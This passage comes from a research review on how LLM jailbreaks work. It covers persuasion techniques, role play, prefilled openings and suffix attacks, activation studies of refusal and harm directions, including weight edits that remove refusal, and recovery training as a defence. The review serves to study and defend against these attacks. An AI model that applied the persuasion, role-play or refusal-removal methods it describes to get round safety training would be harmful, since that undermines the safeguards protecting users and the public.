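*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) compared plain and persuasive versions of 520 harmful requests on six open models. The persuasive versions used psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. Jailbreak success rates rose on every model, for example from 19.4% to 71.7% on Vicuna and from 0.8% to 29.4% on Phi-4.

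A persuasive attack counted as successful if any of the seven rewrites worked, while each plain request was tried only once. Trying a plain request seven times could alone raise the success rate against Vicuna to as much as 78%, so persuasion may explain little of that result. Against Phi-4, seven tries could raise the rate to about 5% at most, so the rewording accounts for most of the increase.

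The most effective persuasion principle also varied by model. Scarcity worked best on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority on Gemma and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. Authority was the least effective principle on Llama 3. A defence against only one principle would therefore protect some models much better than others.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context without the persuasive element. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table gives the rates for each principle,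 with the persuasive element from the published examples.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already fulfilled | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is a relative, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other students often look for the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous chemist, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
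| Scarcity | The system is about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise for the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user took more trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% |

Commitment had the largest effect, but it may not be persuasion in the ordinary sense. The persuasive version put an earlier compliant answer into the conversation, and a model's tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text could produce the same result without any pressure to keep a promise. Excluding commitment lowers the average gain from 16 percentage points to about 12.

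Compliance differed more among the control prompts than it did between most controls and their persuasive versions. It was 19% in the control for liking and 57% in the control for social proof, which already described the synthesis as a common topic in university courses. Small changes in context therefore affected compliance considerably, even without any attempt at persuasion.

Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that an effect in either direction would be visible. They also counted partial answers as compliance, such as those that named chemicals but left out quantities or temperatures. The overall rates therefore don't show how often the models help with dangerous requests in general. But neither choice explains why the models complied more often with persuasive prompts than with controls. They did so in all 21 combinations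 of model and persuasion principle, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

### Subjects and languages

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, applied six of Zeng and colleagues' techniques to 300 harmful questions and translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. On average across five open models, the most effective techniques were endorsement by an authority (70.5%), logical appeal (69.1%) and misrepresentation (67.6%). The least effective was confirmation bias (57.3%), which invites the model to agree with something the user already believes.

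Jailbreaks succeeded most often on questions about high-risk government decisions and political lobbying, and least often on hate speech, where the success rate was 39% to 50% depending on the language. Mondal and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly developers can define each kind of harm. Hate speech has well-established guidelines, while whether a political question is harmful often depends on context.

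A high success rate isn't always due to persuasion. Persuasion raised success over the plain questions by an average of 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3 8B and 31.6 on Gemma 3 4B, with the largest gains for illegal activity, malware and physical harm. On Llama 3.1 8B the average gain was only 11.0 points, because that model already answered many plain questions in these languages, including those about lobbying.

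The jailbreaks succeeded least often in Punjabi, at 58.6% compared with 72.3% in Hindi, but the models weren't necessarily safer there. Llama 3.1 openly refused only 3.4% of the Punjabi prompts and gave incomplete but still harmful answers to another 24.6%. When Mondal and colleagues kept prompts about illegal activity in Punjabi but required answers in English, the success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. Comprehension of Punjabi was therefore good enough for a harmful answer, and much of the apparent safety came from poor written Punjabi.

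A model's weak Punjabi explains some results less directly. Llama-3-Nanda, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English, openly refused 55.0% of the Punjabi prompts but only 15.0% of the Hindi ones. It may refuse when it can't follow a text well, but these figures alone don't rule out that it is more cautious in Punjabi.

The same study provides little evidence that greater capability makes models easier to persuade. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 46.8% of the prompts about physical harm, while the five smaller models averaged about 72%.

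### How would a well-meaning person respond?

Whether successful persuasion counts against the value hypothesis depends on what the prompt says, since some content would rightly change a good person's answer and some shouldn't affect it. The techniques in these studies mostly rely on false facts, claimed authority, argument, or emotional and social pressure, though a single prompt often combines several.

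Some false stories would justify an answer if they were true. A pharmacist who is told that a child has swallowed some tablets is right to say how many are dangerous, even if the story turns out to be a lie. But many of the stories in these experiments wouldn't justify the answer even if they were true. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a user posing as a forensic scientist asked for a social media post that might encourage drunk driving, and GPT-4 wrote one. The post would be just as harmful if a real scientist had requested it and it got out. A careful person might have described such posts without writing a new one.

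People can often check a claim to authority by asking for identification or calling an employer, but a model in a chat usually can't. A well-meaning person who couldn't check would probably give only help that was safe to give a stranger. Some appeals to authority don't concern the real user at all. In Meincke and colleagues' example, the famous chemist is a character in an imagined scene, so the model learns nothing about who is typing or what they will do with the answer. Authority prompts still raised compliance from 25% to 35%. Other prompts cite an organisation's reports on the subject of the request, which shows that people discuss the subject but not that instructions are safe to share.

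Arguments are harder to judge, because a good argument should change a reasonable person's mind. A common one is that people need to understand a crime to prevent it. This is a fair reason to outline how a fraud works, but a much weaker reason to write the scam emails. A well-meaning person would check which of the two the user was asking for.

Models can also distinguish a request for usable content, such as instructions or scripts, from a request to explain the same topic, according to an experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that a model sometimes refused and rewrote them as requests for an explanation. The models then answered 263 of them on all four tries. If refusal depended only on the topic, the rewriting should have made little difference. However, the requests weren't from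 the most harmful category, and some of the effect may come from the wording, because Jordan didn't test rewrites that changed the wording but still asked for usable content.

Emotional and social pressure usually adds no information about how harmful a request is. Praise or a family connection doesn't make a synthesis safer, yet both raised compliance in Meincke and colleagues' experiment. A well-meaning person should ignore such appeals when the stakes are high, though people often give in to them. Social proof is a partial exception, because a request that many students make is more likely to be innocent.

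Meincke and colleagues think that models learn these responses from human text, where people often defer to experts, return favours and treat members of their own group more leniently. Training on human feedback may then reinforce the responses by rewarding politeness and cooperation. Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, a news report on the study, includes a finding that is consistent with this explanation. Two of the study's researchers told Dolan that models become more likely to do something if a survey of people supports it, but that a survey of AI systems has no effect.

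The researchers also said that newer models complied far less when they detected a tactic, so to test time pressure they had to bury a scheduled restart in a long list of dull technical details. The drop in compliance could be a sign of better judgement, since an attempt at manipulation is evidence of bad intent. But a model that resists pressure only when it recognises the tactic will still comply when the same pressure is applied more subtly.

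The form of pressure sometimes hardly matters. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for care, using fear, anecdotes, persistence, citations or confident assertions. The models gave in 35.1% to 39.3% of the time, depending on the tactic, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This suggests that some models yield to insistence in general rather than to a particular psychological trigger, though giving in to a patient isn't the same as helping with a crime.

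The same pressure can have opposite effects on different models. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. The smaller request was for a single negative opinion about a class of institutions. Claude Opus 5 gave one 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. On refused requests from public benchmarks, most of which sought usable content, the technique produced no significant gain on any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

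Jordan tentatively suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their previous turn. A model that has given one hedged opinion can still refuse to rank every institution and insult anyone who disagrees without contradicting itself, but one that has supplied a small piece of refused instructions can't consistently refuse the rest. If so, techniques named after human psychology may work on models for reasons that have little to do with it.

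### Role play and whose words the model writes

A role-play prompt tells the model to write as a different speaker, and it doesn't have to give the model any reason to help. A base model can write as a doctor, a novelist or a criminal because its training text contains the words of all of them. Later training teaches it to write mainly as one character, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. A prompt that gives the model another role may therefore lead it to write as a speaker who seldom refuses.

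A simple formula expresses this account. If $s$ stands for the speaker whose words the model might be writing, then

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x) \, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, s)$$

Suppose the assistant would refuse a request 99% of the time and a criminal character would refuse it 5% of the time. If the prompt gives the criminal a weight of 1%, the model refuses about 98% of the time. If role play raises that weight to 80%, refusal falls to about 24%, even though the assistant would still refuse 99% of the time. The formula only describes behaviour. Finding out whether models represent such speakers internally requires studying their activations.

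Competing objectives offer another explanation of the same behaviour, that the model is still acting as the assistant and is following an instruction to stay in character. The two explanations are hard to separate because popular role-play prompts both assign a character and give instructions. Those that Wei and colleagues took from a public website combined a character with detailed rules and a required opening for the answer. With the most successful prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of requests, GPT-4 to 75% and Claude v1.3 to none.

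Another role-play prompt failed on every request when it was in the user's message to GPT-4. It succeeded on 53% when Wei and colleagues put the same role in the system prompt, where developers normally tell a model how to behave. Both explanations fit this result, since the system prompt is a natural place to establish who is speaking and its instructions also carry more weight.

Claude's resistance to these prompts seems to have come from training against role play, but Claude also refused a harmless request that Wei and colleagues included as a control in the same format. If Claude had been refusing because of harm, it should have played the character and answered that request. It had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format itself, which is closer to an output pattern than to a value.

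Role play remained the most common approach when Giarrusso and colleagues had students attack an Italian chat model. About half of the conversations used impersonation or fiction, and 15.1% of those succeeded, compared with 14.4% of those using persuasion and 6.4% of those using no technique. The students chose their own methods and often combined them, so the small difference between role play and persuasion is little evidence that role play works better. Well-known prompts of this kind may also be becoming less effective, since most of the newer models in Pratap and colleagues' audit refused every public jailbreak prompt.

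A model can write fiction without giving up its concern about harm. A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without printing a working recipe, and a model could likewise stay in character while leaving the dangerous details vague or wrong. Wei and colleagues couldn't have detected this from their labels, because they counted any answer on the forbidden topic as harmful without checking its quality or accuracy. They do report that the answers often seemed informative. If the details are accurate, they provide real help even when a fictional character gives them.

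## What happens inside the model under each kind of attack?

Prefilling, disguise and role play can all produce the same harmful answer, so researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and helped anyway. To find out, they measure the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Each list usually holds thousands of numbers.

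### How to find a direction and test it

Researchers look for a concept in the activations by comparing averages. They run the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the activation $h(x)$ at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (4, 7) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference $r$ is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the direction $\hat{r}$, (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with $\hat{r}$, which measures how strongly the activation points that way, is 8 for the harmful average and 3 for the harmless one.

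A signal can track harm without affecting what the model writes, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without driving the car. Researchers therefore change the signal while the model is running. They can add the difference or remove the component along the direction:

$$h' = h + r \qquad\qquad h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

In the example, adding $r$ moves the harmless average from (1, 3) to (4, 7). Removing the component along $\hat{r}$ moves the harmful average from (4, 7) to (−0.8, 0.6), whose dot product with $\hat{r}$ is zero. If such a change alters the model's behaviour, and an equally large change in a random direction doesn't, the direction $\hat{r}$ plays a causal role.

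Some internal signals track whether a request is harmful but have little effect on whether the model refuses it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, a language model that doesn't use the usual transformer design. One of its internal quantities separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but replacing it with a constant barely changed the refusal rate, which went from 91.7% to 95.8% on 24 requests.

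### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction that passes the test in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones to compute a candidate direction at every layer and each template token after the user's instruction. They then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

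Removing this refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights so that no layer could write to the direction. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the requests in one benchmark, up from 7.0%. The same edit left Llama 3 70B's scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics within half a percentage point of the original, so refusal can be removed with little loss of ability.

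The model's refusals may not depend only on this direction. After an edit removed the direction completely, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Something other than the direction must have kept most of the answers harmless when the model had that prompt.

It is also unclear what the direction represents, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. When they added it to a request for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may represent danger, or it may have made the model start a refusal and the model then generated a reason for it.

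One experiment used the refusal direction to study a single optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix attached, the refusal signal at the end of the prompt fell to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. Attention heads bring information forward from earlier tokens, and the heads that contributed most to the signal normally drew on the harmful instruction. With the suffix attached, they drew mostly on the suffix instead. The attack therefore weakened refusal before the model wrote its first word, though the evidence comes from one suffix on a very small model.

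### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both, because the two nearly always occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025, NeurIPS), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated them by measuring activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the template's closing markers. They chose these positions because deleting the closing markers made models refuse much less often, which suggested that the refusal forms at those markers.

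They then looked at cases in which a model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled the harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The model therefore seems to represent harm at the earlier position and its decision to answer or refuse at the later one. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

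Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals can't show whether the two differ. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore adds a question after the request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A stronger impression of harm should then lead to "Certainly", and a stronger tendency to refuse should lead to "No".

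For a harmless request, an unaltered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a push towards refusal alone would have favoured "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because adding that direction may make negative words more likely regardless of the model's judgement, which could hide a change in that judgement.

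Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected its internal judgement of harm. This may help explain why Qi and colleagues could undo Llama 2's refusals in six training steps, since the training only had to break the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2. It flagged 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. The harm signal was apparently still high for most of the persuasive requests Qwen2 answered, so persuasion probably didn't work in those cases by making the request seem harmless.

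### Persona, rewriting and code

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most direct comparison of semantic attacks. It introduces a training method, also called HARC, that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, but first it measures how existing jailbreaks affect each direction. One jailbreak gives the model a persona that ignores its rules, another uses a second model to reword the request until the target complies, and the third hides the request in a piece of code for the model to complete.

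In Llama 3.1 8B, successful prompts that used the persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Those that used rewriting left the refusal signal active but pushed the harm signal below its level for ordinary harmless requests. Those that used code lowered both signals to about their levels for harmless requests.

These results help to show whether the model detected the harm, which the jailbroken answers couldn't. In Li and colleagues' terms, the persona attack looks like a refusal failure, since the model detected the harm, and the code attack looks like semantic evasion, since it didn't. The rewriting attack shows that fluent jailbreaks can also keep a model from detecting the harm. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational questions. Some of them may also have asked for something less harmful than the original, in which case a low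 harm signal would be partly correct.

In the rewriting result, the model answered even though the refusal signal was active in the prompt. This is hard to explain if that signal alone determines whether a model refuses. The signal may have been too weak, or refusal may also depend on the harm signal.

Chua and colleagues then looked for the same signals while the model wrote its answer. They computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. They compared harmful answers with harmless ones to get the harmfulness direction, and refusals with harmful answers to get the refusal direction.

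Both signals returned to about the level for plain harmful requests during answers to the persona and rewritten prompts. For code, the harm signal returned only weakly. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change course. This fits the earlier experiment in which Zhang and colleagues restored refusals hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer by starting a new assistant turn.

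The measurements during the answer are weaker evidence of recognition than Zhang and colleagues' returning refusals. The plotted values come from the token at which each attack's signal peaked, which favours high readings. The readings may also partly reflect the words in the text rather than any judgement about them. For example, Kwon measured a harm signal at the start of an answer. It was 2.80 when the model wrote its own refusal, 0.22 after an agreeable jailbreak opening, and even lower, at −0.82, after an opening about a fun fact.

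The pattern was also less clear in Qwen2.5 7B. The persona and rewritten prompts produced moderate to high readings on both directions, though code prompts again looked like harmless ones. Qwen's harmfulness and refusal directions were also much more alike during the answer than Llama's, so a reading on one partly measures the other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

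### What prefilling leaves untouched

A prefilled opening can't change how the model processes the request, because the opening comes after the request and each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. This follows from the model's design and doesn't need an experiment. Kwon's July 2026 study adds a measurement of how strong the harm signal in the request is and an explanation of why that signal fails to produce a refusal.

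Kwon trained a classifier to detect harmful requests from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling the answer with a short agreeable phrase cut refusals from 100 to 3 out of 100 harmful requests. The activations still clearly indicated harm in the requests that the model then answered. The classifier gave them an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

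The harm signal still had some influence when the opening was weaker. With a non-committal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. Comparing the signal's strength in a refused request and an answered one was enough to tell which was refused 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. So a strong opening seems to override the signal, which otherwise makes refusal somewhat more likely.

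Kwon achieved a 42% recovery by restoring the harm signal in the first half of the answer, but some of that recovery may come from disturbing the model rather than from the harm signal itself. In a related test, adding the harm direction throughout the answer restored refusal for 48% of requests, while adding random directions of the same size restored it for 14% on average.

Kwon had more success with the full average difference between the model's early activations when it refused a request and when it complied after a prefill. Adding this difference to the first half of prefilled answers restored refusal for 74% of a new set of harmful requests and raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. A random change of the same size restored refusal for none of the harmful requests. The state that leads to refusal can therefore be restored after a prefill, but the harm direction captures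 only part of it.

### The base-model control

An opening might work by suppressing something that safety training built, or by making a harmful continuation more likely, as it would in any language model. To separate these explanations, Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending directly to the opening. Refusal in the chat model rose from 3% to 24%. In a control that blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusal was 1%.

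Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base model, which has no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking access to the opening cut the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking cut the share from 68% to 30%, and the control left it at 66%.

The opening therefore has a similar effect on a model with no safety training, which suggests that autoregressive consistency is the main cause. Safety training seems to matter more once that effect is broken. The chat model then tended to return to refusing, while the base model's text became less coherent. Of the probability that moved away from complying, the share that went to refusal words was about eight times as large in the chat model as in the base model.

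These results come from one independent researcher, and most of the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Prefilling also reduced refusals in larger models, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3. But blocking access to the opening didn't clearly restore refusals in the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Even in the small chat model, it restored them for only about a quarter of requests, so the opening must also influence the answer by other routes.

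Attacks on sampling settings and token scores also don't change how the model processes the request, because they act on the logits, which the model computes afterward. They can affect later activations only by changing which tokens the software chooses.

### When a stronger refusal signal makes things worse

In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened the refusal signal in Mistral-7B, and the success rate of role-play attacks rose from 63.5% to 78.0%. If a persona works by lowering that signal, strengthening it should have stopped these attacks.

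The same method did help Falcon-Mamba, where the attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 30.0%. After the change, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer typical of refusals, compared with 13 before, but in at least 28 answers the model then went back to helping. Bosco and Srinivasan think the same thing happened on Mistral, where they also applied the method more strongly. That may explain why the success rate rose there, though part of the increase could instead be a measurement error, because their judge sometimes counted broken text as harmful.

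This resembles the experiment by Lyu and colleagues in which a short harmful span undid a refusal that had already begun. In both cases, the model started with a refusal, but its later text followed something else in the context. With role play, the persona remains in the prompt after the disclaimer.

Bosco and Srinivasan also measured the persona, as the average change that the role-play text makes to the model's activations on a harmful request. In Falcon-Mamba, this persona direction pointed partly away from the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.30. They then altered one or both directions at a single layer. Strengthening refusal alone reduced the success rate of role-play attacks to 38.0%, suppressing the persona alone reduced it only to 79.5%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%.

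This is some evidence that role play moves the model towards a different speaker, since lowered refusal doesn't explain the whole effect. But the persona direction may also reflect the prompt's instructions to stay in character. The combined method also worked less well in a separate test on Mistral, where it reduced role-play success from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it failed on two models with other designs.

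### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

The HARC measurements suggest that semantic attacks work in different ways. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found evidence that these attacks still have partly similar effects on a model's activations. They computed the average change that each type of jailbreak made to the activations of harmful requests. In four chat models that were easy to jailbreak, these changes had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66.

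They then took prompts that had succeeded with one type of jailbreak and subtracted the average change for another type. This often restored refusal, even when one jailbreak was readable text and the other a gibberish suffix. Subtracting random changes of the same size did much less.

Ball and colleagues propose that jailbreaks share an ability to lower the model's perception of harm. Effective jailbreaks did lower the harm signal in most of the models they tested, but a larger drop didn't clearly make a jailbreak more effective. When they removed the harm component from the average changes, the changes remained almost as similar to one another as before, so the jailbreaks must also share something else.

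The proposal also conflicts with HARC's result that a persona leaves the harm signal high. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues mainly measured the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated only in later layers. Researchers who measure the middle layers could therefore mistake a weaker refusal signal for a weaker harm signal, though Ball and colleagues used different models, in which the two directions may not follow the same pattern across layers.

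In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Field and Casper came closer to HARC's view. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma 7B with 35 methods, and trained classifiers to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. A linear classifier was right 93% of the time on methods it had seen in training, but its average accuracy on unseen methods was 64%, where guessing would give 50%. A more flexible classifier was right only 59% of the time on unseen methods. If every attack depended on the same feature of the prompt, a classifier trained on some methods should have worked well on the rest.

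The flexible classifier had still detected something that affects behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues used it to guide changes to Gemma's activations, the share of harmful answers rose from 17% to 74%, compared with only 26% when they used the linear classifier. Part of what makes a jailbreak succeed may therefore not lie along any single direction.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Subtracting the average change a jailbreak makes to the activations moves them back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model usually refuses. This could restore refusal however the original attack worked. Kirch and colleagues instead tried to predict which prompts would succeed, and such predictions appear to depend more on the type of attack.

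### What do these directions measure?

Researchers define the refusal direction in different ways. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which reports that models refuse less when they have to answer with a single letter, compares requests that a model refused with requests that it didn't. The second definition is closer to refusal as behaviour, while a direction found the first way could easily also represent whether a request is harmful. Results about one paper's refusal direction may therefore not apply to another's.

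A model may also have more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those for safety reasons and those for tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though the safety ones were relatively close together. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a shared core, combined with features that shape the style of each kind of refusal.

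*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. Their findings are consistent with Arditi and colleagues' experiments, because one direction can be enough to control refusal even if others can control it too. But the findings make it risky to treat a low reading on one direction as proof that a model has no inclination to refuse.

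A blog post argues, more radically, that the refusal direction tracks register rather than danger. Register means whether a sentence is a command, such as a request for a bomb-making tutorial, or a statement, such as a description of how bombs work. The post tests this with 20 sets of sentences that vary register and harmfulness separately, measuring each sentence along the refusal direction in nine small models. Register explained about eight times as much of the variation as harmfulness did. In most sets, the harmless sentence had a higher reading than the harmful one.

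The objection has limited force against the work described above, because the post's direction came from comparing short phrases of refusal with short phrases of agreement, which already differ in register. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so a contrast between commands and statements is unlikely to explain their direction. The post also computed a second direction from pairs of commands that differed only in harmfulness, and register still dominated. But this was the direction in which the pairs varied most, which isn't necessarily the one they had in common. The post also didn't test whether removing either direction changes what a model refuses.

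The broader warning about style is fair, because a "harm" reading can partly measure how closely a request resembles the training examples. Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from two different datasets, which probably differ in more than harmfulness. Kwon's classifier gave an average harm score of 0.97 to harmful requests phrased like its training data, but only 0.49 to harmful requests from another source.

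Controlled comparisons still show that models represent more than style. Bosco and Srinivasan matched harmful and harmless requests for wording and sentence structure. Given one of each, a classifier using surface features identified the harmful one only 54% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier using Falcon-Mamba's activations. Kwon compared harmful requests with and without alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of them, and the two groups had almost identical harm scores.

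Alarming words did matter for harmless requests. The model refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 8% of ordinary ones, though some of that gap may come from other differences between the two datasets. The dangerous-sounding requests had an average harm score of only 0.225. These refusals are the counterpart of a successful jailbreak, because the model refused without registering much harm.

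The evidence is mixed on whether optimised suffixes lower the harm signal as well as the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues showed that a suffix lowers the refusal signal, and cite earlier work in which the harm signal remained. Ball and colleagues, however, found that effective jailbreaks, including suffixes, generally lowered the harm signal.

The table collects these measurements. The persona, rewriting and code entries are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the persuasion entry is based mainly on Qwen2.

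| Attack | Harm recognised in the request | Harm recognised in the answer | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | Yes, and the attack can't change this | Probably, since refusals return if a new turn begins | Unchanged in the request, overpowered in the answer |
| Sampling settings or altered token scores | Same as without the attack | Not measured | Unchanged in the request |
| Optimised suffix | Disputed | Not measured | Lowered to about the level of harmless requests |
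| Persona | Yes | Yes, strongly | Lowered in the request, returns during the answer |
| Repeated rewriting | No | Yes, strongly | Active in the request, but the model still answers |
| Code disguise | No | Weakly | Lowered to about the level of harmless requests |
| Persuasion | Usually | Not measured | Generally lowered |

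## Does training against one kind of attack protect against the other?

Researchers can test whether structural and semantic jailbreaks exploit the same weakness by training a model against one kind and testing it on the other. This doesn't require reading the model's activations. If the weakness is shared, the model should also resist the other kind better. If the weaknesses are separate, the improvement should be mostly limited to the kind it was trained against.

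The earlier formula for prefilling helps to predict when protection will carry over. It multiplies the probability that the model starts a harmful answer by the probability that it continues. A semantic attack has to raise the first probability. Suppose a rewording raises it from 0.1% to 50%, and the model continues 90% of the harmful answers it starts. The attack then succeeds 45% of the time. Training that cut the probability of continuing to 3% would reduce this to 1.5%, even if it included no reworded requests. But if the wording also hides the harm from the model while it writes, the probability of continuing might stay at 90%, and the training would not reduce the attack's success rate.

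Training against one kind of attack can also appear to protect against the other because extra safety training makes a model refuse more of everything. A good experiment therefore counts refusals of harmless requests and compares the model with one given the same amount of ordinary refusal training.

### What recovery training repairs

In their recovery training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to minimise

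$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(a \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(b \mid u)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer to it, and $a$ is a refusal. In the second term, which preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, $u$ is a harmless request and $b$ is the original model's answer to it. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model learns to switch to a refusal after them without learning to write them. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which makes the example an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

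The success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% for a five-token prefill and from 57.0% to 4.5% for a 40-token prefill. For an attack that varies the sampling settings, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. The formula predicts this last drop, since unusual settings make a harmful opening more likely and the model can now return to refusing after one.

The success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, but only from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. A suffix stays in the prompt after the model has written its opening words. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix could lower the refusal signal, so it may also make the model less able to switch to refusing once it has begun to comply.

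Lyu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 on ordinary refusals and another on responses that begin harmfully and then refuse, using the same requests for both. A 25-token prefill succeeded 75.3% of the time on the first copy and 3.8% on the second, so extra training on ordinary refusals doesn't explain the gain against prefilling.

Qi and colleagues compared three attacks, all structural in this report's terms, and did not test persuasion. Their results show that one repair helps against several ways of getting past the opening refusal, but not whether it helps when the user gives the model a reason to comply.

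### Harmful text in a new place

Training against one structural attack can fail to protect against another, even a closely related one. In their earlier experiment, Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful span inside a refusal. To defend against this, they developed a form of recovery training that searches for the model's weakest points.

For each harmful request, they cut a refusal off at 32 random points and added the same 50-token harmful span at each. They then scored every result by how readily the model would continue the harmful text, compared with restarting a refusal:

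$$\Phi = H - R$$

$H$ is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer, and $R$ is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. If $H$ is −0.5 and $R$ is −2 at one point, the score $\Phi$ is 1.5 and the model strongly favours the harmful text. Training taught the model to give the refusal from the point with the highest score.

The table compares three versions of Llama 2 by attack success rate.

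| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Training on harmful openings | Training on inserted spans |
|---|---|---|---|
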